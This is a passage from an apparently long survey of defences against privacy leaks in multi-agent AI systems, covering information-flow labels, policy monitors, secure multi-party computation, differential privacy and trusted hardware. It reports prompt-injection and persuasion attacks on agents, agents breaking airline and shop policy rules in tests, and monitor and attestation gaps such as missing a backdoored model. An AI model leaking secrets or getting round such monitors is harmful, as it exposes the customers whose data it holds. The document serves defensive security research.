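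Somebody still has to find the dangerous combinations. Six sources can form 57 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. The bank needs to list only the smallest dangerous sets, because a rule against {A, B, C} also covers any larger set that contains them, but the software won't detect it if the bank leaves one out. *SPA* (2026), which proposes flow control for agents that persist from one query to the next, notes that a system with richer rules is only as secure as the rules people write for each tool.

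A rule about whole tables is also too broad. It would block a report that takes Keller's name from A, Marti's appointment time from B and a list of desks from C, even though nobody could learn anything about Osei from it. Labels for individual customers would avoid this, but a language model reads everything in its prompt as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes choosing which parts to label separately as an open difficulty.

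### When cautious labels spread

The call centre got no answer, even if the assistant was only going to say "bring your passport", because the software can't easily tell which inputs influenced a model's words. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. This is safe, but the label can quickly become too restrictive for the agent to do its work.

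*APPA* (2026) proves that labels updated this way can only become stricter or stay the same. If five departments may read an agent's data at the start, five steps that each exclude a different department leave nobody able to read it. This especially affects agents with permanent memory, because one sensitive document can restrict everything they do afterwards.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much the arrangement of agents matters in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their main tests used 1,000 artificial tasks, each with 20 tool calls divided among five agents. Some calls introduced a "high" label, and any agent that received it kept it. They measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it, and compared each arrangement with an ideal one in which agents that needed each other's results had direct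 links.

With four sensitive calls per task, the share was about five percentage points above the ideal when all messages went through a central coordinator. It was four points above for a hierarchy of managers, three for a ring, and essentially zero when every agent could contact every other. A coordinator that forwards one sensitive message picks up the label and spreads it to the agents it contacts next. Labels spread less in arrangements with more direct links, with a correlation of −0.96, though this covers only nine arrangements.

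Direct links add work, because somebody has to monitor them. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. But labels still spread in the ideal arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that owners also need a safe way to remove labels. They probably overestimate the harm, because they count every call under a high label as a loss, and a real policy would allow some of those calls.

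FIDES avoids some of the spread by hiding data from the model. The planner stores a tool's result under a name such as "desk 1" and shows the model only the name. The model can still have the mail tool insert "desk 1" into Osei's confirmation letter, and the software checks the label of the hidden value before it sends the letter. Hiding the data would also prevent accidents like the one with the expense report, because a model can't output a conclusion if it lacked the data to draw it. It doesn't help when the model needs to read the value to decide what to do next.

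For those cases, Costa and colleagues let a separate model without tools read the hidden value and reply in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can then treat such a narrow reply as safe to release, which is a form of declassification. This is risky when replies can be combined, because three yes/no answers that each look harmless are enough to identify one of five desks. A system that releases data in small pieces therefore has to track what it has already released, as in query auditing.

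*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs actually influenced an output and keeps only their labels. In tests, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, significantly more than six of them, and still kept nearly all the labels that mattered for detecting attacks. A rule about combinations would need these estimates to be very reliable, because if the software wrongly drops the label for table C, a rule against combining tables A, B and C won't apply.

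### What the working systems have blocked

FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. With its security rules in force, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a model that reasons before it answers. The extra machinery slightly reduced performance, since FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic planner with the rules switched off. The tests covered attacks that make an agent send restricted data or take a forbidden action, but not cases where harmless items become sensitive when combined.

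The best-known result for PCAS, a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%, comes from customer-service tasks, none of which involved a forbidden combination of data. Tallam nonetheless cites it as progress on the aggregation problem. Palumbo and colleagues chose six tasks for an airline and a shop, each designed to lead an agent to break a particular rule, such as by adding baggage nobody had requested or sending a refund to the wrong payment method. Three models attempted each task five times. They complied in 43 of 90 attempts when the policy was only in their prompt and in 84 of 90 with the monitor.

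The percentages also measure completed tasks rather than compliance. With the monitor, no attempt broke a rule, and the six failures were other mistakes, such as leaving a passenger out of a booking. The monitor guarantees that agents follow the written rules, even when those rules are wrong. In the original version, the monitor blocked every cancellation where the customer said the booking was accidental. A later version, which renames the system FORGE, points out that such a customer may still qualify, for example by cancelling within 24 hours.

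*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested similar controls against people who try to persuade an agent to reveal private records. Its system, FlowSeal, labels each record with its owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the model has been misled. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Part of the check relies on a separate language model that compares the proposed text with the protected records. This model could recognise a paraphrase of a record, but only if the owner had already labelled the record as sensitive, so facts that are harmless alone get no protection.

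### Sending only what a tool needs

Labels determine who may receive data but not whether the recipient needs it. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) adds a check for minimum-necessary disclosure, a form of data minimisation. Before an agent sends a tool call, the software checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool is an appropriate recipient. It then sends the value, removes it, or holds it back until the user agrees. In a hotel booking, for example, it would send the dates but might ask the user about the phone number and remove the home address.

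The experiment used four models and 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. An "unauthorised release" means the agent sent a value without the required permission.

| Protection | Unauthorised release, standard tasks | Unauthorised release, high-risk tasks | Task success, standard | Task success, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
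| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction protected the data slightly better, but the agents then failed many more tasks. ArguShield's success rates assume that users approve every value the task needs. In practice, someone who gets a dozen approval requests a day may refuse some of them, or approve them all without reading.

Fu and Fu tested only direct over-disclosure. Because the software checks each value separately, it can approve every part of a dangerous combination. For example, a pharmacy may need a customer's date of birth, a delivery service may need her postcode, and a clothing shop may need her sex. Sweeney used these three details to identify patients, and a company that runs all three tools would receive all of them.

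*PrivacyFlow* (2026) comes closer to addressing the inference problem. It counts a message as a leak if the message omits a sensitive fact but gives the recipient enough context to deduce it from what they already know. Before acting, the agent has to predict what the recipient could work out, so the approach again depends on the model's judgement. That judgement was weak when Gemini 3 Pro had to estimate what an attacker already knew.

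### Does one mechanism cover both kinds of leak?

Lahjouji and Colaco compared nine kinds of protection for agents and concluded that only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and inference across sessions. They recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced mechanism.

That conclusion is a reasonable judgement about what information-flow control could do. A combination is dangerous because of where its parts came from, and information-flow control is the only protection the survey compares that follows data from source to destination and can block it on the way. But the conclusion isn't based on tests of combinations. The experiments in FIDES, one of the survey's main examples, concern prompt injection. The conclusion also needs an exception for counts and totals, where a global privacy budget limits what all the answers reveal together, in one session or many.

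How much the tracking covers depends on who combines the data. If one agent combines the results of its own tools, or several agents pass fragments to each other, a dependency graph can record the whole path because it lies inside the system. If a receptionist learns from agent B that Osei has the 10:30 appointment and then asks agent C which desk the 10:30 appointment is at, the receptionist combines the answers outside the system, where the graph can't record it. FORGE deals with part of this by treating each new message from a user as dependent on the latest message that the user saw in the conversation. Palumbo and colleagues describe this as a convention, not a claim about what caused the message. The convention wouldn't connect two separate conversations.

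To cover those, the bank would have to keep a record of everything it has delivered to each person and apply its rules to the total. The agents would also have to keep the labels in memory after a conversation ends. The tracking software would then serve the same purpose as the shared query log, with the advantage of also recording which sources contributed to each answer. Like the log, it can't detect when two colleagues share what they were each told.

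### Splitting the data among agents

An owner might hope to avoid all this by giving each agent only part of the data. The most often cited evidence for this approach is *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a team of agents reduced leaks by 18% on one benchmark and 19% on another.

In the first benchmark, several people discuss a secret about a colleague, along with ordinary business, before the colleague joins the meeting. A model then has to summarise the meeting without revealing the secret or leaving out the business. In the team version, one agent lists what happened, a second decides which items are private, and a third writes the summary. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

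| Set-up | Revealed the secret | Left out public information | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent, told to reason step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three agents, private items marked | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| The same, but the writer can't see the transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Three agents, private items removed | 15.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |

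The 18% drop is in percentage points, from 23.0% to 5.0%. A single agent that reasoned step by step leaked even less, though it left out much more. The team's overall failure rate was only slightly lower than the single agent's unless the writer worked without the transcript. With GPT-4o, removing the private items led to more leaks than marking them, although removal should be safer. With Llama 3.1 70B, removal led to far fewer leaks (3.0% against 24.0%), so the best design seems to depend on the model.

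These experiments mainly split the work, not the data. The first agent always reads the whole meeting, and in half the versions the agent that writes the summary can read it too. The secret is a single fact that somebody stated aloud, so nobody had to combine pieces of information to learn it. Li and colleagues provide decent evidence that a separate privacy check helps, and some evidence that keeping the full transcript from the writer helps. They don't show that a secret is safer when several agents hold pieces of it.

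Other experiments suggest that splitting data between agents isn't enough to protect a secret, at least when the agents answer freely. In the 119 scenarios with separate tables, the attacker assembled the secret about two thirds of the time from agents running on Qwen3-32B or Gemini without special defences. Agents can also undo the split by sending each other more than they need to. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that the frameworks they examined protect messages between agents and shared memory much less than they protect outputs. If all the agents write to one memory, it will hold all the fragments by the next session.

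Splitting data between agents does limit the damage when one of them makes a mistake or falls for an attack, because that agent can reveal only what it holds. It also creates boundaries where software can check what passes. Palumbo and colleagues took a personal assistant that kept one memory for everybody it dealt with and replaced it with four agents, one each for private life, the user's manager, project colleagues and clients. They allowed questions between the agents in only four of the twelve possible directions.

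In the demonstration, the manager's agent asks whether the user, Alex, is free that week. The private agent's first reply mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch, and the monitor blocks it. The second reply gives only the times Alex is busy or free. The split works here because every message must pass the monitor. But the monitor uses a language model to recognise reasons in the text, so it can miss one. It also doesn't stop the manager from asking every week and noticing that Alex is always busy on the same morning.

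### When another organisation runs one of the agents

Everything so far assumes that one owner controls the software between the agents. PCAS's guarantee holds only if every action passes through its monitor and the dependency graph is complete. Suppose the bank hires an outside company to plan its branches, and that company runs agent C. The bank can record what it sends to agent C, but not what agent C combines it with or who sees the result. As Lahjouji and Colaco note, each party then observes only its own side of the exchange.

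Labels are much less effective once data passes from the bank to another company. The bank can attach conditions to the data it sends, an approach called sticky policies, but these work only if the other company's software can interpret and follow them. Even an honest company may use different labels, so data marked "restricted" at the bank becomes "internal" at the planner. Reliably identifying the calling agent doesn't help with this, because the bank still can't tell what the agent will do with the answer.

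The bank's safest course is to treat the whole company as a single querier. It would keep one record of everything its agents have sent to the company, and refuse to send anything that the company could combine with earlier messages to work out a secret. This protects against combinations of the bank's own data, but it means refusing some useful requests. It can't stop the company from combining the bank's data with data from elsewhere, which was the problem with Alice's two hospitals.

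## Can agents compute a joint answer without pooling the data?

The bank can't see what an outside company's agents do with its data, and the company may be just as reluctant to hand over its own. Sometimes both need only an answer that depends on their combined records. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate such an answer while keeping their inputs private. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* gives the privacy requirement that the parties learn their own output and nothing else.

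### Four banks and an average

Suppose our bank and three competitors want to know the average number of customers per bank in debt counselling. Each bank's agent holds its own bank's figure (41, 28, 63 or 36) and won't reveal it to the others.

Each agent splits its figure into four shares. It picks three random whole numbers from 0 to 999, then chooses a fourth so that all four add up to its figure, ignoring the thousands. Our bank's shares, for example, add up to 2,041. The agent keeps one share and sends one to each of the other agents. Each column below shows the shares one agent ends up with.

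| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our bank: 41 | 512 | 87 | 903 | 539 |
| Bank 2: 28 | 264 | 731 | 150 | 883 |
| Bank 3: 63 | 95 | 402 | 618 | 948 |
| Bank 4: 36 | 777 | 320 | 46 | 893 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 648 | 540 | 717 | 263 |

Each agent adds up its column and publishes only the total. The four totals add up to 2,168, so the banks have 168 customers in debt counselling between them, an average of 42.

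This method is called additive secret sharing. Lecture slides by Blanton state that all the shares together reconstruct the secret, and any smaller number of them reveals nothing about it. Someone with three of our bank's four shares can't narrow down its figure, because every possible fourth share is equally likely and the total could be anything from 0 to 999.

The protocol assumes the agents follow its steps, so ordinary software rather than a language model should do the arithmetic. The protocol also can't detect whether an agent has entered a false figure.

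### What the average gives away

If agents 2, 3 and 4 share their figures after the calculation, they can work out our bank's figure without breaking the protocol by subtracting theirs from the total: 168 − 28 − 63 − 36 = 41. If they already knew the other 40 names and suspected that Ruth Osei was on the list, they could now confirm it.

*Multi-Party Computation with Conversion of Secret Sharing* (Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Steinfeld, 2012) describes the classical guarantee that a coalition learns nothing beyond what it could work out from its own inputs and the output. Here, the coalition can work out everything from those inputs and the output. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) notes that the standard threat models leave out this kind of leakage, and studies it for average salaries, prompted by surveys of the gender pay gap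 in Boston.

A tracker works too. If the banks repeat the calculation without ours, the total is 127, and anyone who knows both totals can subtract to find our figure. Query auditing would catch this. For sums, the auditor needs to know only which banks took part in each calculation, so the agents could audit themselves without revealing their figures. But an auditor that allowed for a coalition of three would have to refuse even the first calculation, so the banks would have to add noise to get any answer.

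### Adding the noise together

Each agent adds random noise to its own figure before splitting it into shares. If a single agent added the noise for everyone, it could subtract that noise afterwards. With separate noise, a coalition of three can remove its own but not our bank's.

Our bank's noise therefore has to be large enough to protect its customers on its own. At ε = 0.5, its standard deviation must be about 2.8. With four banks adding noise independently, the standard deviation is about 5.6 for the total and 1.4 for the average. A trusted outsider would have to add noise only once, giving a standard deviation of 0.7 for the average. If the banks were sure that no two of them would collude, each could add about a third as much variance, reducing the standard deviation of the average to 0.8. Someone therefore still has to guess how many banks might collude in order to choose the noise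 level.

With this much noise, the three competitors can still estimate our bank's own figure to within a few customers. Adding enough noise to hide that figure too would make the average useless.

### When the records have to match

Totals are an easy case because each bank can protect its own figure before the figures are combined. Answers that depend on comparing records one by one are harder to compute.

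Suppose two lenders have the same 10,000 customers, and each has a list marking those who missed a payment to it. They want to know how many customers missed a payment to exactly one of them. This number is the Hamming distance between the two lists. One person's record can change it by at most 1, so a trusted outsider with both lists could answer with a typical error of about 1 at ε = 1.

McGregor, Mironov and colleagues (2011) studied the case without the outsider in *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, a corrected version of their 2010 conference paper. They required everything each lender sees during the exchange to be differentially private with respect to the other's list. Any such protocol must have an error of around √*n*, give or take a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 customers, that is on the order of 100 instead of 1.

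The proof by McGregor and colleagues starts with random lists. If the messages are private, each customer's mark remains uncertain even to someone who has read all the messages and knows every other mark on that list. The two lists also remain independent of each other. The number of customers marked on both lists is then too unpredictable for either lender to estimate with an error much smaller than √*n*. The Hamming distance is no easier to estimate, because it equals the total number of marks on the two lists minus twice the number of customers marked on both.

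Randomised response, in which each lender flips some of its marks at random before sending the list, comes close to this limit.

For some other questions, the loss is far worse. McGregor and colleagues constructed one where a single record again changes the answer by at most 1, but the error must grow in proportion to *n*, which leaves the answer nearly worthless. In 2010, they also claimed this for the looser version of differential privacy with a small δ, but they withdrew that part because the proof contained a mistake. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020) proved almost the same result for the looser version, with an error of about *n*/log *n*.

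These limits apply to protocols that must stay private against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Lenders who accept protection only against adversaries with realistic computing power can use secure computation to do the trusted outsider's job, including adding the noise, and regain the small error. A third party that colludes with neither lender would also help. The guarantee that Ghodosi and colleagues describe holds even against unlimited computing power, but it covers only coalitions of fewer than half the participants. With two participants, it doesn't protect against even one curious lender.

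Alabi and Khabiboulline (2026), in *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy*, found a way around the limit without assuming limited computing power. The parties exchange quantum messages, which they can't copy and still return unaltered, and each party adds its own noise. The expected error is at most slightly more than 2/sinh ε, or about 1.7 at ε = 1, however long the lists are. The privacy protection fails if one party measures the first message and then abandons the protocol, so the method suits only parties that can be relied on to finish.

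For the bank, the difference between combining totals and matching records matters more than the quantum result. Branches with separate customers can combine noisy counts with little overhead, but agents A, B and C would have to match records to answer many joint questions.

### Language agents behind encryption

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to protect the data that language agents handle. In the simpler version, a tool encrypts every item it retrieves so that only people in the right role can decrypt it. If an agent confuses two employees called Aron and Aaron and sends a manager the wrong salary, neither she nor the agents that pass the message along can read it.

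A stronger version also protects calculations. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She runs a query that returns her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and Bob's otherwise. She is entitled to see either salary, but which one she gets could reveal whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The software therefore encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to all three salaries can read it.

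This is the same rule as the join of reader lists in information-flow control, and it has the same gap, which is that anyone allowed to read all three of the bank's tables may also read the combination. The agent that does the calculation also normally reads the raw data, so it pools the fragments itself. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that a decrypted result reveals whatever can be inferred from it, and suggest adding differential privacy.

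They report that privacy held in all 914 test scenarios and that the agents gave correct results in 84%. The encryption guarantees privacy as long as someone has labelled every item correctly. The 84% overstates the agents' accuracy, because the total appears to count the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of error. In the other 338 scenarios, which include attacks and mix-ups, the published rates of correct results average about 63%.

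Fully homomorphic encryption lets the agent calculate with encrypted numbers, so it doesn't need to read the data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation for language models at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. The four banks would avoid this overhead because they need only twelve private messages and a few additions. But nobody seems to have measured how reliably language agents would use such a protocol as a tool.

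### Trusted hardware

The other route pools the data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The four banks could send their figures to a program running there, which would add noise once and return only the average. The result would be as accurate as if a trusted outsider had computed it, and the same approach works for matching records. Before sending anything, each agent can request remote attestation, a signed report of which hardware and software are running.

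The banks then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Forough and colleagues stress that attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so a model with a hidden backdoor would pass. An operator may also learn something from timing, memory use, or which tools an agent calls and when. At our bank, if an agent opens the debt-counselling calendar just after Osei telephones, the operator could link Osei to debt counselling.

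Some systems save time by protecting only part of a model and reusing precomputed secrets, which can create further weaknesses. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that exploited this reuse to recover the weights of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine and their language model on a protected graphics processor. *AgenTEE* (2026) takes a similar approach on small devices with Arm processors, isolating the agent, the model and other applications from each other.

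| Protection | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Protected graphics processor, reported by Forough and colleagues | The same processor without protection | 4–8% less throughput |
| Omega, by Bodea and colleagues | Ordinary virtual machines | 7% more time per turn |
| Omega | Containers, a lighter way to separate programs | 36% more time per turn |
| *AgenTEE* | Ordinary execution on the device | Less than 5.15% |

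These overheads seem acceptable for most office work, but Omega's figures are incomplete. Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype without the hardware barrier meant to separate the agents from the software supervising them. They estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%. The timings also exclude attestation measurements. These took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for an agent, but the system can reuse most of the results. Checking each request's input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. Omega isn't designed to resist physical attacks or leaks through timing.

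The hardware does not protect the answer itself. If the program returns an exact total, three banks can still subtract their figures from it.

### The monitor is a pool too

Several of the defences against dangerous combinations need a component that receives every agent's history. The two agents that gave away Lisa's injuries needed a common log, and PCAS needs a complete dependency graph. At the bank, such a record could contain Osei's customer number, her appointment time and the desk. Anyone who can read the record can learn her secret without questioning an agent. Lahjouji and Colaco list logging systems among the places where an adversary can find data that never appears in a final answer.

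If the bank records only which tables each person has used, it can enforce only the overly broad rule about whole tables. To apply the rule customer by customer, the monitor has to make the same inference it is meant to block, linking a question about Tuesday at 10:30 to customer 4472, and customer 4472 to Ruth Osei.

A central log is the easiest to build and can catch any combination that passes through the bank's own agents. But its administrators can read everything in it, and one break-in exposes all the fragments. Encrypting the stored file helps if someone steals the disk but not if someone takes over the monitor, which has to decrypt the entries to check the next question.

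Keeping the log inside trusted hardware shuts out the administrators. Omega encrypts each entry and numbers it with a counter that can only go up. Without the counter, an operator who couldn't read the log could still replace it with an older copy, and the monitor would lose its record that somebody had already used two of the tables. Forough and colleagues warn that many hardware-protected systems are vulnerable to this kind of rollback.

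Omega's log would still need changes before the bank could use it this way. Omega keeps a separate log for each application, so one person could collect fragments from two applications without either log showing the combination. It also sends users the relevant part of the log with each result so they can check what the agents did. The bank would have to remove any fragments the user wasn't meant to have from this extract. Omega's rules can count calls to each tool and combine conditions, so they could probably express a limit on the three tables. The published examples cover attacks such as stealing a password or tricking an agent into buying two guitars, but none involves harmless facts that become sensitive together.

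Agents could instead send each other summaries, but this avoids a central log only if the summaries are brief. The collaborative voting scheme that Patil and colleagues tested replaces one pool with several, because every agent receives the fragments the others have disclosed. A summary such as "this person has an appointment time for customer 4472" reveals less, but it still shows other agents who has been asking about whom. Such summaries also work only if the agents know beforehand which details will matter.

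If the bank has listed its dangerous combinations, secure computation could reduce this further. Before agent C answers, agents A and B would each enter yes or no to indicate whether this person already has that agent's fragment about the customer. Agent C would learn only whether to answer or refuse. A refusal would still reveal that both other agents had answered, but no agent would hold the full history. The agents would have to agree on which customer and which person they meant without exposing the records that connect them, which is again a matching problem.

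No published test seems to have compared these three kinds of monitor on the same agents, or measured how long a secure yes/no check would take. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects a system of agents from end to end, and they describe long-term document stores as unprotected in every deployed system. So even if the bank secured the monitor, an agent's memory could still contain the fragments.
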